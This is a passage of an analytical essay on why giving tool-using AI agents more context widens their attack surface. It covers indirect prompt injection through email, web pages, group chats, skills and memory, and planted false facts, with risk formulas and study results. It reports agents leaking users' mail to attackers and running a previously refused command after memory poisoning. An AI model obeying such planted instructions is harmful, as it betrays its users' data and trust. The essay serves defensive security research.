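# Why more context gives tool-using AI agents a larger attack surface

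## How agents read, act and come under attack

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine or an email client, reads what they return, and uses the results to choose its next step. Its context is all the input it has when it makes that choice, whether text, images or instrument readings. Agents with more context tend to do better work because they can look up what they would otherwise guess. But they also read more material written by strangers, some of whom are hostile. For this reason, security researchers often claim that more context means a larger attack surface. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and presents a broad version of this claim, that each design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

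It is close to a truism that more context gives an agent a larger attack surface, if that means more ways in for an attacker. It is less certain that more context leads to more harm. Harm depends on how likely the agent is to read hostile content, how likely it is to act on it, and how much damage the action can do. An added source (anything that puts content into the context) may raise some of these and lower others.

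### The agent loop

A travel assistant might be able to read a user's email and calendar, browse the web, send messages and pay for bookings. The user might ask it to arrange a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon for under €900. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the travel assistant would use much the same mechanism.

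The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's rules, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, and feeds them to the model. The model then produces more tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the first request would be to search the inbox for the conference invitation. The model cannot open the inbox itself, so the software runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

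On the second pass, the context holds the organiser's email with the dates, along with any other messages that matched the search. The model requests the calendar, which shows a meeting on the last afternoon. It then requests flight pages, hotel pages, and reviews of the two hotels that fit the budget, in that order. Each result goes at the end of the context, and the model uses the whole context to make each new choice. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

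Nothing leaves the context until space runs out. In Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, so a hotel review that the assistant read at step five is still in the context when it pays at step twelve. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt nears the model's maximum length, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which may well retain content from a hostile page.

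*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) splits the context at any step into four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and the observations it has collected from outside. The rules and the request come from people the agent should obey, and they stay the same throughout the task. The observations grow with almost every step, and they can include untrusted content, which is content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. Nearly everything the travel assistant reads is untrusted in this sense. Anyone can email the user, many calendars accept invitations from outsiders, and whoever runs a hotel's website controls what is on its pages.

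### Instructions and data in one sequence

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, instead obeyed an instruction inside it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He traced it to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text in one string.

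Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

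A database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token from the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection and should plan to reduce its likelihood and impact.

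Developers mark up the sequence by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that give it a role, such as system, user or tool, and they train models to give some roles more weight than others. But the tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and a model can lose track of them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes were trained on identical text in different tags, so they could learn only the effect of the tags. In a short conversation, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked them as the user's words. The tags made almost no difference because the model went by how the text read. This result comes from one conversation and one small open model, though the paper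 reports the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

The text that endangers an agent usually comes from someone other than the user or the developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an application retrieves outside material, a third party can plant instructions in that material to make the application serve the attacker. They called this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can put the instructions on a web page and wait for a search to find it, or email them to the victim, and needs no password or contact with the model. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools.

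Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* records a case from January 2026 involving the email assistant Superhuman. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions planted in one untrusted message led the assistant to send the attacker material from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The company treated it as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

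### Planted falsehoods

A hotel page can mislead the travel assistant without instructing it to do anything. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two websites that offer the same airline tickets for £100. One plants an instruction telling the agent to disregard competitors even if they are cheaper. The other only describes its refund policy, promising to return 90% of the price after three days. If that description is false, an agent looking for the cheapest ticket will still buy there, because the promised refund makes the ticket look cheapest.

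Input spoofing here means feeding a system false facts or readings, without any instruction, so that it decides wrongly. The system doesn't have to use a language model. For example, a forged satellite signal can mislead a ship's navigation. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which sorts attacks on agents into types, also lists misinformation separately from indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that searches for hidden commands will find none in a false refund policy, and, as Schlichtkrull argues, the wording of a claim rarely shows whether it is true.

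Agents are quite easy to fool with false search results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models factual questions and a web search whose results they had rewritten to give a plausible wrong answer. When the wrong answer appeared in the results, the agents repeated it 68.0% of the time on average. Even on questions they got right without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave the wrong answer about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

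False information doesn't have to come from a web page. The tests in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) run the real tool and then alter its output, keeping the format intact so that the call appears to have succeeded. Unlike planted instructions, which are always deliberate, false data can also come from stale summaries and unit-conversion bugs, so a defence against spoofing also protects against some ordinary errors.

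### What an attack surface measures

Security engineers had the term attack surface long before there were agents. The US standards body's glossary entry, NIST's *attack surface*, defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, made this precise enough to measure. Their attack surface has three components:

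1. Entry points and exit points, the parts of the program that receive data from outside or send data out.
2. Channels, the connections an attacker can use to reach the program.
3. Untrusted data items, the stored files and records that both the program and an attacker can touch.

In the travel assistant, the functions that fetch web pages and search the inbox are entry points, and the functions that send email and make payments are exit points. The messages in the inbox are untrusted data.

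Manadhata and Wing then prove something close to the popular claim. Suppose system A's attack surface includes everything in system B's plus at least one more item, and the two systems are otherwise alike. Every attack that is possible on B is also possible on A, and the extra item permits at least one new attack. An assistant that gains a source and loses nothing is like A, and its earlier version is like B.

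That theorem concerns what is possible and doesn't establish how likely or how bad the new attacks are. In an earlier paper, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007), Manadhata, Tan and colleagues call simply counting entry points misleading, because they don't all offer an attacker the same thing. Their method weights each item by the damage an attacker could do through it divided by the effort of gaining access to it, then adds up the weights within each component.

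Even the weighted total can mislead. Manadhata and Wing compare a system that has 1,000 entry points of weight 1 with one that has a single entry point of weight 999. The first has the larger measured surface, but they concede that it is intuitively safer. They therefore recommend the measure only for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program. An assistant that reads a thousand web pages and can only write a summary is too different from one that reads a single inbox and can empty a bank account for the measure to compare them reliably.

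Another simplification in the method matters more for agents. Risk is ordinarily calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability. Manadhata and Wing could not estimate the probability that a given piece of code has an exploitable flaw, so they set it to 1 everywhere. That is a sensible precaution for a programmer deciding what to remove, but it ignores how often an attack works, which researchers can study in agents by running the same attacks many times.

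### The argument and the reply

Spelled out, the case for the claim runs like this:

1. An agent with more sources reads more content.
2. Outsiders can write to some of those sources.
3. Agents sometimes act on what outsiders have written.
4. So each added source raises the risk.

The first three statements are hard to dispute, though the second fails for some sources. For example, a price list that only the user's employer can edit adds very little to the attack surface. The conclusion also assumes that adding a source changes nothing else, and the reply to the argument disputes this assumption.

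The reply is that more sources expose errors. The travel assistant can't catch a false refund policy if it has only the hotel's own page, but it can if it also has the booking site's terms and reports from past guests that contradict the policy. Schlichtkrull tested a version of this on 19 models from 2024 and 2025, using 60 scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document. Without extra context, the models passed the document on to the user in 61.7% to 98.3% of cases. When the context also included a fact-check and a warning about the source, the worst model did so in 31.7% of cases and eight models never did.

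It is unclear how widely this reply applies. Yang and colleagues let their agents search without limit, but fixed the wrong answer to each question in advance, so more searching could turn up the same falsehood again. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one. Extra sources help only if at least one is accurate and the agent acts on the disagreement. The reply also applies mainly to falsehoods. An instruction to forward the user's mail makes no factual claim, so an accurate source may have nothing to contradict.

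### Expected harm

Ordinary probability gives a way to keep these considerations apart. For one source and one task,

expected harm = exposure × compliance × damage.

Exposure is the chance that the agent reads hostile content during the task. Compliance is the chance that, having read it, the agent carries out a hostile instruction or adopts a planted false claim. Damage is the average loss when it does. The formula is the textbook rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and nobody has published it as a model of how agents behave. When there are several sources and the probabilities are small, the total risk is roughly the sum of the products for each source.

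Invented numbers can illustrate how the parts interact. Suppose the travel assistant encounters a hostile hotel page on one trip in 1,000, obeys it one time in ten, and loses €500 when it does. The expected loss is 5 cents a trip. A second source with the same properties doubles that to 10 cents. Suppose the assistant must also ask the user before any payment above €50, which caps the loss at €50. With both sources, the expected loss falls to 1 cent, a fifth of what it was with one source and no cap. An agent's authority is what it may do and see. Least privilege, the rule of granting only the authority that the present task needs, limits the size of the loss.

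The three factors are not independent, because attackers choose their targets. An assistant that can make large payments is worth more effort to attack, so greater potential damage will probably lead to greater exposure and more carefully written attacks. Figures collected when attacks on a type of agent are rare may not hold once attacking it becomes profitable.

Most experiments report a single attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues count a success when the planted content affected the run and the attacker achieved their goal. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with five models and 169 attacks through email, group chat, files and web content, and found total success rates between 10.7% and 29.6%. Such a rate combines exposure (how often the agent meets hostile content) with compliance (how often it then acts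 on it), unless the study separates the two. These tests lead the agent to the hostile content during an ordinary task, so the rates mostly reflect compliance and don't measure how often a working agent would meet such content.

The total also depends heavily on the mix of sources. Group-chat attacks succeeded with every model and made up 15 of the 169 cases. The most resistant model's 10.7% success rate amounts to 18 cases, so all the other routes together can have produced only about three successes against it. The group-chat attacks may have succeeded partly because the assistant's software could pass a group message to the model under a role that carries instructions. By contrast, Willison reports a public challenge from June 2026 in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw assistant, and none succeeded. That assistant ran Claude Opus 4.6, one of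 the five models in LivePI, and had explicit rules against acting on the contents of emails.

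## Why agents are given more context

Most tasks depend on facts that are in neither the user's request nor the model's training, such as when a conference starts. An assistant that read nothing from outside would be safe from every attack described so far, but it couldn't find these facts. Recent experiments give some idea of how much an agent loses without them.

### Plans made without the facts

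In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent either had all the facts from the start or had to get some of them from a simulated person, who disclosed them mainly in reply to specific questions. One such fact was that a vehicle had to return to the depot by 10:00. Depending on the model, 5% to 28% of first plans were impossible to carry out when the agent had all the facts, compared with 58% to 98% when some were held back. On a scale from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an unworkable one, the average score of GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, worsened from 0.03 to 0.60. The researchers built the tasks so that the missing facts would matter, and facts missing at random would probably matter less.

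Question answering shows a similar gap. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) scores answers by their overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.596 when the correct answer appeared somewhere in the model's context and 0.123 when it didn't. Some of that difference may exist because questions with hard-to-find answers are harder anyway.

A larger context window also helps, at least on long jobs. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, one with a 200,000-token window and one with a million-token window, on 42 tasks. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve, even though both could keep notes in files.

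### Good's theorem

Decision theory offers a more general argument for reading more. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could calculate Eclipse's chance of winning from just the fact that the champion jockey is riding, or from everything known about the race. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second calculation if both are correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had made similar arguments earlier, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

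Suppose a reasoner can make a free check before acting. Let P(e) be the probability that the check yields the finding e, and EU(a | e) the payoff the reasoner expects from action a after that finding. Good proved that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e).

The left side is the expected payoff of checking first and then taking the best action given the result, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing one action now and sticking to it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz sums up the proof by noting that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Informally, someone who has checked can still take the action they would have taken anyway, so checking can't leave them worse off in expectation.

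Checking is better than not checking only if some possible finding would change the agent's choice. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent blends candy using records that list the wrong prices for two syrups. The agent gains by asking about maltose, because its true price changes the best recipe. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe the same, so the agent gains nothing by learning it.

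Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of evidence, or experiment, more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any expected losses that the other allows. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first experiment's result could reproduce the second's by processing it or adding noise. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) deals with the general equivalence of these two rankings. A full set of hotel reviews, for example, is at least as informative as the average star rating, because anyone with the reviews can calculate the average. By the same reasoning, an ideal reasoner never gains from having its reading cut or summarised, so an agent that does gain must fall short of the ideal in some way.

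### A check that an attacker may control

Suppose the travel assistant must choose between two hotels, only one of which is within walking distance of the conference, and it has no reason to favour either. If it guesses, it will be right half the time. If it instead consults a map site that identifies the correct hotel 80% of the time, and picks that site's answer, its success rate rises to 80%.

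Now suppose an attacker controls the site with probability q and always makes it name the wrong hotel when in control. An assistant that trusts the site is right only when the attacker is absent and the site is accurate, which has probability 0.8(1 − q). This falls below 50% once q exceeds 0.375.

| Chance that the attacker controls the check (q) | Agent always trusts the check | Agent knows q and guesses when that is better |
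|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 50% |

An agent that knows q never does worse than guessing, as Good's theorem requires. At q = 0.5, it could do better by picking the hotel the site doesn't name, which would be right 60% of the time. But an attacker who expected this could have the site tell the truth one time in five, which would make the site's recommendation useless whether the agent followed it or picked the other hotel. Against an attacker who adapts, the agent can only count on being right 50% of the time.

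Trusting a source is worse than guessing only if the source is hostile more than a third of the time, and few sources are that bad. If the attacker controlled the map site on one trip in 1,000, the assistant's accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The case for reading the site is therefore very strong if accuracy is the only concern.

The example treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but an attacker would usually aim for one that costs a lot. Suppose the right hotel is worth €10 to the user, an honest mistake is worth nothing, and a deception costs €300. Trusting the site then beats guessing only while q is below about 1%, so the agent can tolerate far less risk of attack than before, even though the check is just as accurate.

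### Where agents break the premises

Good's theorem applies to a reasoner that meets several conditions, which the philosopher Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. Agents violate most of these conditions to some degree.

First, the reasoner must be sure that it will learn correctly from what it finds. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who is better off not looking at a result, because his captor is about to insert a mindworm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees. Spoofing is a milder problem of the same kind, since it exploits an agent that trusts a source more than it should. The theorem guarantees a gain only by the reasoner's own estimates. If the assistant believes that q is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, it expects to choose the right hotel 76% of the time but does so only 40% of the time. Comparing several sources may help it estimate q better,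 but nobody can supply the true q for the whole web.

Yang and colleagues' agents, which gave up correct answers for planted ones more than half the time, seem to have trusted their search results far too much. Sometimes the developer's instructions don't let a model discount its search results at all. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from retrieved text. It scored about six points lower with unaltered search results than with none. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. The test without search results necessarily used different instructions, so the six-point gap isn't an exact comparison. Still, a model with such instructions can't ignore the check, which is the option that protects the ideal reasoner.

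The reasoner must also then choose by its own preferences. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst available action. Prompt injection produces something similar. A planted instruction to forward the user's mail may change what the agent tries to do while leaving its beliefs about the world quite accurate. The left side of the inequality is calculated as if the agent takes the best action after each finding. If an attacker picks the action after one of them, the left side can fall below the right, by an amount that depends on the agent's permissions.

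This makes reasoning a weaker defense against injection than against spoofing. An agent can still give a dubious claim little weight after reading it, but once it obeys an injected instruction, it is no longer exercising judgment on the user's behalf. An agent that can't reliably resist such instructions may therefore have to decide whether a source is worth the risk before opening it. Agents resisted most of the attacks in LivePI, but the theorem doesn't allow for even occasional obedience.

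A further condition is that checking doesn't change the world. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. Schwarz describes a case in which someone has filled two boxes with prizes according to whether she expects the player to look out of the window first. On one standard theory of choice, the player does better not to look. Attackers also act on what they expect others to read. If assistants routinely consult hotel reviews, people have a reason to plant reviews for them, which makes the reviews less reliable.

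### The cost of reading

Good's result applies only when the cost of the evidence is negligible, a condition Torsell quotes from the original note. For a language model, that cost includes fees, delay, and a loss of accuracy that can occur even when every source is honest.

Giving a model more documents with a question usually helps at first. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), the gains levelled off at ten passages, and scores on two sets of hard science and mathematics questions then fell significantly because the model started to return blank answers. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a sharper drop. When the system passed the model 100 documents instead of ten, the chance that they included a relevant one rose from 94% to 100%, but the accuracy of its answers fell from 66% to 50%. The extra 90 documents rarely supplied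 anything new and gave the model much more to read through.

The point at which extra documents start to lower accuracy seems to depend on the search engine. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that accuracy peaks at one to three documents with good search engines. With a weak one, it was still rising at five, the most tested. The paper attributes this to where the answer appears in the results. A good engine usually puts it first, so later documents are mostly noise, whereas a weak one may not return it until the fourth or fifth result. This seems plausible, though the paper leaves a proper test to later work.

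Tools also use up context, because the software has to describe each one to the model. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models became about ten points worse at picking the right tool as the list grew from 10 to 100. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) summarises a larger study by Kate and colleagues, which found drops of 7% to 85% with between 49 and 741 tools. But *GatewayBench* (2026) found no loss with GPT-5.1 in one set-up, where the model completed 52.3% of tasks with 158 irrelevant tools and 54.0% with 358. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent succeeded on nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, though it used nearly twice as many tokens with 200. With 2,000 tools it couldn't run, because the descriptions didn't fit in its context. When the agent called its tools by writing code, it had the same success rate with 200 tools and used about a sixteenth of the tokens.

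Longer input can make a model less accurate even when the added text is blank. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and put filler between the facts and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces, though the effect varied a lot between models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on a set of school mathematics problems and a version of Gemini gained 6. All of these models are now old.

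Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested newer models on generated documents and included questions about people and things the documents never mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 models invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could accept that much text invented answers to more than 10%. An agent that reads more may therefore state more falsehoods of its own, in addition to any that an attacker has planted.

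Agents build up their context over many steps, and the evidence conflicts on whether this helps them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models on difficult web searches. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered answers they had expressed doubts about, well before they ran out of space. Hard questions take longer to research, which would explain some of this, but the models also stopped early on questions they usually got right. Telling them to keep searching made almost no difference. Discarding all but the latest tool results, with occasional summaries, raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 54.4% to 62.9%, but the model also searched for longer, making more than twice as many tool calls on two of the three test sets.

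*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history in context, and by half with a shortened history. Mittal concludes that errors accumulate with the number of steps and that trimming the context to save money is likely to backfire.

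The two studies' results may differ because they removed different things. Mittal's shortened condition removed the agent's own earlier work, which it needed for the next step. Xia and colleagues' trimming removed old tool results, many of them from searches that had found nothing useful. If that is the explanation, developers should keep the agent's own notes and discard web pages it has finished with. Most untrusted content also comes from those pages, so removing them could improve both accuracy and security. The studies' tasks and models differ too much to be sure of this, and losing too much history may make an agent easier to mislead.

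### Choosing what to look up

If reading has a downside, an agent should look something up only when the likely improvement in its decision outweighs that downside. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into agents that can ask the user questions. For each possible question, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how much better its final choice would be after hearing it. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for taking the user's time. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

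The rule accounts for the stakes. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal guessing game, so a question not worth asking in the game could be worth asking a patient. Across games, diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It relies entirely on the model's own probability estimates, so their accuracy limits how well it works.

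Other agents gather context themselves. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) describes InfoSeeker, an agent that reviews what it has done, identifies what it is unsure of, and takes actions to find out before it revises its plan.

Current models are poor at telling on their own which facts matter. Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that would change the best plan with similar-sounding decoys that wouldn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned only 37% of what it needed.

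In both of these experiments the answers came from someone the agent could trust, and the main drawback of asking was that it took that person's time. With a web page that a stranger could have edited, the expected harm from reading it also counts against opening it. A page that is free, quick to read and almost always harmless could still fail Dong and colleagues' test if it was unlikely to change the decision. An agent that judges relevance as poorly as those in Tang and colleagues' tests would open many such pages, taking on the risk for little or no benefit.

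## How each added source raises the chance of reading hostile text

To plan one trip, the travel assistant may read dozens of emails, flight pages, hotel pages and reviews. Almost all of them are harmless, but an attacker needs the assistant to read only one that isn't. The chance of reading hostile text therefore depends on both how much the assistant reads and how common such text is.

### Many small chances

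Call each email, page, file or tool result an item. Suppose that every item has the same probability p of being hostile, and that one item being hostile makes no difference to the rest. A single item is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n items are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one hostile item is what remains:

exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The values of p in this table are invented, to illustrate how quickly exposure grows.

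| Chance that an item is hostile (p) | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

While exposure is low, it is close to n × p, so an agent that reads twice as much is about twice as likely to encounter hostile text. Growth slows as exposure rises, since it can't pass 100%. If an agent's existing sources give it exposure E, and a new source would give it exposure F on its own, the total becomes E + (1 − E)F. The new source adds nearly all of F when E is 1%, but only about a third of F when E is 63%.

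Despite this slowdown, further sources still add risk for an agent that is already heavily exposed, because each hostile item is another chance for it to obey. Suppose p is 1% and the agent obeys one in ten of the hostile items it reads. Over 100 items, it has a 9.5% chance of obeying at least one hostile item, whereas multiplying its exposure of 63.4% by one tenth would give only 6.3%. For an agent that often reads several hostile items in one task, the compliance figure in the expected-harm formula has to be the chance that it obeys at least one of them.

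### Why real sources depart from the formula

Hostile items tend to cluster. Suppose 1% of hotel reviews are hostile and the assistant reads ten. If the hostile reviews are scattered at random, the assistant has a 9.6% chance of reading at least one. If they are all on a few sites where every review is hostile, and the assistant takes all ten reviews from one site, the chance is only 1%, but when it happens, all ten are hostile.

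The web looks more like the second case. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages from only 285 hosts. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Ten more pages from a site the assistant already reads may therefore add very little exposure, while ten pages from ten unfamiliar sites add nearly ten times p.

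Exposure also rises because attackers put their text where agents are likely to look. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a fake documentation page for a Python package. The page was filled with search terms so that it would rank highly when a person or agent looked for help with that package. Such a page hardly changes the average for the whole web, but it matters a lot to an agent that searches for that package. An average taken over the web can therefore badly understate the risk of a search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one page in a million is hostile, but a hostile page reaches the top ten results for one query in 1,000. An agent that reads the top ten results then has an exposure of 0.1% per query, a hundred times what it would have from ten random pages.

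Email is more exposed because an attacker who knows the address can write to the victim directly. The chance p of hostile text in email depends mostly on whether anyone thinks the user is worth attacking.

For other sources, p is close to zero. The price list that only the employer can edit increases n but barely increases exposure. A company database that stores comments customers typed into a form is less safe than it may look, because outsiders can write to part of it. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing where the content originally came from, not just which system stores it.

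### Sources the agent never opens

The n in the formula is the number of items the agent actually reads, which may be far smaller than the number it could read. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured the difference on 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report. Each task came with a sequence of three tools that would solve it. Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of one tool call, varied which call that was, and recorded whether the agent got that far. The results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, were:

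| Tool call carrying the planted text | Tasks in which the agent reached it | Of those, tasks in which it obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2nd | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3rd | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 4th | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

The attack's success rate fell largely because many tasks ended before the agent reached the planted text. In one task, the user asked what meetings were coming up that week. The agent checked the calendar and answered, so it never opened the contact list, which contained the planted text. Between the first call and the second, the number of tasks in which the agent reached the text fell by more than half, while the share of those in which it obeyed fell only from 67% to 57%. A reader who saw only the success rates could easily mistake this reduced exposure for growing resistance.

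By the third call, the agent obeyed the hostile text in only two of the seven tasks where it reached it. Rashidi suggests that an agent with harmless results already in its context is harder to divert, but calls this a hypothesis, and seven cases are too few to test it. With only 20 tasks per position, the 60% success rate is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 78%. The zeros in the last two rows are also largely due to the study's design, because no task needed more than three calls.

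Letting the agent take seven steps instead of three or five made almost no difference, because it stopped as soon as it had an answer. A higher step limit raises exposure to hostile text only if the agent uses the extra steps to read more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the hostile text at any position, but it called no tools in nine of the 20 tasks where the text was in the first tool output. Rashidi warns that the attack's success rate against Haiku would move towards the rate for GPT-4o-mini if Haiku had to call a tool every time. The data give little support to that, since Haiku resisted in all 11 tasks where it did call one. The warning is still sound in general, because an agent can score well on an injection test without ever reading the hostile text.

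A source the travel assistant opens on every trip, such as the inbox, therefore adds more exposure than an equally hostile one it opens only when the others fail. Long tasks remove much of the protection that comes from leaving sources unopened, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls will reach content that Rashidi's agents would never have seen.

### Ways into the context

Published studies and incident reports describe at least nine kinds of entry channel:

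| Channel | Who can write to it | What brings it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often commenters or sellers | The agent searches or follows a link |
| Email and calendar invitations | Usually anyone who has the address | The agent checks the inbox or calendar |
| Group chats | Any member of the group | Someone in the group addresses the agent |
| Shared files | Anyone who can edit or supply the file | The agent opens the file |
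| Code repositories | The owner, and people who post issues or comments | The agent reads, fetches or installs code |
| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | The agent calls the tool |
| Tool descriptions and add-on skills | Whoever publishes the tool or skill | The software loads them so that the agent can use them |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose content the agent has saved | The software recalls it in a later task |
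| Link previews | The owner of the linked page | The software fetches them automatically |

One agent can have most of these sources at once. For LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a working Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a web browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They attacked it through seven channels: the three chat services, email, a to-do file on the server, public code repositories, and tutorials on a code-sharing site. They tested 50 cases each for email, the file and the tutorials, five for each chat service and four for the repositories. How often the agent obeyed the malicious instructions varied greatly between channels.

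The group chats show how a new source can undo an existing restriction. The attacker's account had never paired with the agent, so the attacker couldn't send it a direct message. But the attacker could mention the agent in a shared group, and that message went into the agent's context.

Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) looks for hidden text addressed to AI in issues, pull requests, comments and README files. It separates attacks from the hidden text that projects use to coordinate their own agents. This coordination text isn't malicious, but it makes hidden instructions a normal thing for an agent to find.

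A tool's description enters the context before the agent has called anything, so whoever writes it can put text in front of the agent. Skills, which are ready-made packages that teach an agent a task, add text in a similar way. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, examined 221 skills for OpenClaw and found that 70% asked for more credentials than they needed and 43% contained patterns associated with command injection. Such patterns are a warning sign but don't prove that the publisher meant harm.

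The formula assumes that each task starts afresh, which isn't true of an agent with long-term memory. Check Point Research demonstrated this on an OpenClaw agent in a Discord chat. Over a series of ordinary messages, a user with no special privileges filled the agent's long-term memory with notes that it came to trust. The agent then ran a harmful command that it had refused before. If the software recalls a hostile note in every later task, the chance of exposure in each of those tasks is 100%, however careful the agent is about what else it opens.

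### Content that nobody asked for

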